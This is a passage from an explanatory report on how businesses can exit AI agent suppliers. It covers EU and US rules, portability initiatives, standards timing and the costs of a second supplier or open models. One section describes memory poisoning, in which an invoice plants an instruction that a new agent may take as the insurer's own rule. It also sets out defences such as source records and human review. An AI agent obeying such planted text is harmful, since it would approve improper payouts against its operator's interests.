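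Contracts for these functions must also include a transition period in which the supplier continues the service, as the text reproduced by Unified Compliance shows. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* points out that the law sets no universal deadline for an exit. A firm has to complete its exit within the length of interruption the function can tolerate, which might be two days for the claims agent.

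Firms have considerable freedom in how they test. Orbiq's *Free DORA Exit Strategy Template (2026)*, from a company that sells compliance software, includes a log for tabletop discussions, partial data extractions and full simulations. A discussion would probably not reveal that half the agent's history is encrypted. The insurer would find out in minutes if it gave yesterday's export to another model and asked it to settle ten open claims.

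DORA requires the insurer to plan its exit but does not specify what a supplier must export. The Data Act helps to fill that gap, and A-Team Insight's *EU Data Act + DORA* suggests that firms reuse their evidence of switching under the Data Act in their DORA exit plans. Together, the two laws come closer to an exit standard than either alone, but neither mentions agent memory or tasks in progress.

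### M-25-22, NIST and the Data Transfer Initiative

OMB memo M-25-22 applies to US federal contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts. A May database entry from the OECD, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026), describes the memo as guidance that agencies use, and nothing appears to have replaced it since.

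Under the memo, contracts must include terms against lock-in where applicable. These can cover knowledge transfer, the portability of data and models, the agency's rights to code produced under the contract, and clear prices. When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should immediately agree with the vendor on the data format, a transfer plan, and anything that could end the agency's access. Agencies may also favour vendors that do not require minimum spending or offer exclusive discounts.

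The memo probably covers more of the exit than most private contracts do. But it lets each agency choose its protections and does not name session records or live tasks, so a vendor could deliver only the final documents and claim to have returned the agency's data. It also excludes AI in national security systems, so it would not have helped the Pentagon replace Claude on its classified networks.

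NIST, the US standards institute, is earlier in the process. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work that began in February: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST requested comments on security by 9 March and on identity and authorization by 2 April, according to Captain Compliance's *NIST Launches Landmark AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The identity work could produce a common way to list an agent's permissions. None of the three is mainly about leaving a supplier, and the initiative appears not to have produced an exit standard by early December.

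The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) is a non-profit that helps companies build tools for moving personal data. In *AI & Data Portability*, it argues that people should be able to download their data, including the personal data that customises an AI product, or send it directly to a competing service. Model weights and training data would stay with the supplier. DTI has published a common schema for conversation histories and runs a registry that vets companies before they receive people's data.

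These proposals would help Clara more than the insurer, whose price lists and fraud rules are not personal data. They are also voluntary, and DTI does not campaign for particular bills. In *The shifting locus of AI portability* (September 2026), DTI called progress "inconsistent and very incomplete". DTI can locate chat histories and define a schema for them, but an agent's personal data may be spread across its memory, files and settings.

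Some of the largest suppliers want a narrower scope. In December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Notion backed a letter from Interoperable Context (2026) that supports sharing instructions, skills and documents among agents but would let conversation histories and memories stay within an agent or platform. The insurer could then take its claims manual and payout script but might have to leave behind two years of notes. The letter cites users' and platforms' expectations of privacy, which are a good reason not to share histories automatically but a poor reason to refuse a customer that asks for its own.

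### Private data and hostile instructions

A full export puts a lot of private information in one file. An employee could send the insurer's export to the wrong address and expose thousands of customers' illnesses, debts and home repairs. The supplier already has the same information in one place, but each export creates another copy that can leak.

Encryption, as in Ferro's proposed format, reduces this risk because someone who steals the file can't read it. The new supplier normally has to read the notes to use them, so DTI wants the companies in a direct transfer to check each other's security. But a supplier could cite distrust of the new one to keep a customer from leaving, and *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) lists lack of trust between services as an obstacle to portability. A standard would need to let customers download their data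 themselves even when the old supplier distrusts the new one.

People can also export less. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has built a tool to demonstrate safer switching, according to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). The insurer could leave out closed claims that no longer matter, though it would have to decide which those are.

Imported notes can contain hostile instructions, which *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* calls "memory poisoning". This is a risk for the insurer as well as for Clara. For example, a dishonest repair firm might write in an invoice that its bills need no receipts. If the old agent saves this as a note and the export omits the note's source, the new agent may take it for the insurer's own rule. A signature on the file doesn't help, because it only confirms that the poisoned note hasn't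 changed since it was signed.

Recording the source would let the new system treat anything from an invoice as a claim to check. *memorywire* also proposes that people see and approve changes to memory before they take effect. An employee who spent 20 seconds on each note could read 5,000 of them in about 28 hours, which fits into the five days the example allows for checking memory. The poisoned note would have been just as dangerous if the insurer had kept its old system, and the move may be the first time anyone reads it.

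### Early standards and the incentive to invest

A standard can make a poor design permanent if it arrives too early. MCP's designers removed sessions in July 2026, so a regulator that had made them compulsory a year earlier would have forced suppliers to maintain an abandoned feature. Specifying what an export must contain is safer than specifying a protocol. A regulator could also require a result, for instance that an independent successor can continue 95 of 100 open claims without contacting the old supplier. That test would still make sense if suppliers stored memory completely differently in 2030.

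The objection about investment is harder to settle. A supplier may spend years developing an agent that learns well from corrections. If customers can take everything it has learned to a cheaper competitor, the supplier earns less from that work and may do less of it. Zep, which sells memory software, argues that AI companies regard the memory they store about users as their main competitive advantage. If so, few will make it portable without pressure, but pressure could reduce what they spend on improving it.

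A standard can limit this effect by giving the customer the notes but leaving the supplier the software that writes and selects them, as the Data Act probably does. Customers also invest effort in agents, and an insurer that expects to lose every correction when it leaves has less reason to correct the agent carefully. No study has measured which effect is larger for agents.

Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, propose increasing pressure on suppliers gradually. They would first use MCP to give applications a standard way to read and write memory, with built-in security, and use existing data rights to their full extent. If independent memory services still failed to develop, regulators could consider penalties, such as treating a supplier that forces customers to use its own memory store as guilty of illegal tying (making the sale of one product depend on taking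 another). This order gives suppliers time to find better designs, but a customer that has to leave next year would gain little from the later steps.

### A second supplier or an open model

Instead of waiting for a standard, the insurer could keep a second supplier in use. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, an opinion article by an entrepreneur, reports that the share of enterprises running three or more families of AI models rose from 68% to 81%. These enterprises may still be unable to replace a supplier quickly, because a company may use one model for programming, another for translation and a third for claims, with no substitute for any of them. *Why Synthesis Engineering Exists* (2026) argues that switching models solves only one of three problems, because the customer may also need to change the runtime and keep its accumulated state.

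In the sealed-state example, preparing a second supplier in advance would take 115 days of connecting, testing and relearning, and cost €57,500. If the first supplier then closed, the insurer would still have to reconstruct the memory and the open claims, but this would cost up to €45,000 instead of €132,500 for an unprepared exit, a saving of €87,500. On these figures, the preparation pays for itself only if the chance of a forced exit is at least about two in three, before counting the second supplier's fees or any discount it helps the insurer win from the first.

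The better reason to pay for a second supplier is that it can take new claims the next morning. But an insurer that can tolerate a week of late payments on spoiled food may be better off spending the money on good records and a yearly exit drill.

Running an open-weight model goes further. Nobody can withdraw weights the insurer has downloaded, and the insurer can keep the session records and reasoning as plain text on its own machines. Messer thinks the best open models have nearly caught up with the closed ones and cost much less to use. They are still some months behind, which may not matter for reading receipts. However, the strongest open models are Chinese, and M-25-22 directs US agencies to buy as much American AI as they can.

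For a single claims agent, the savings could disappear. One full-time engineer at €500 a day costs about €110,000 a year, more than the supplier's €100,000 fee, before the insurer buys any hardware. Savings are more likely if the same machines and staff support ten agents. The insurer still has to test and approve each new model, although it can choose when, and it needs dated notes, a task list and test cases. If its only engineer resigns and nobody else understands the memory database, the insurer has to reconstruct much the same things as a customer leaving a supplier.
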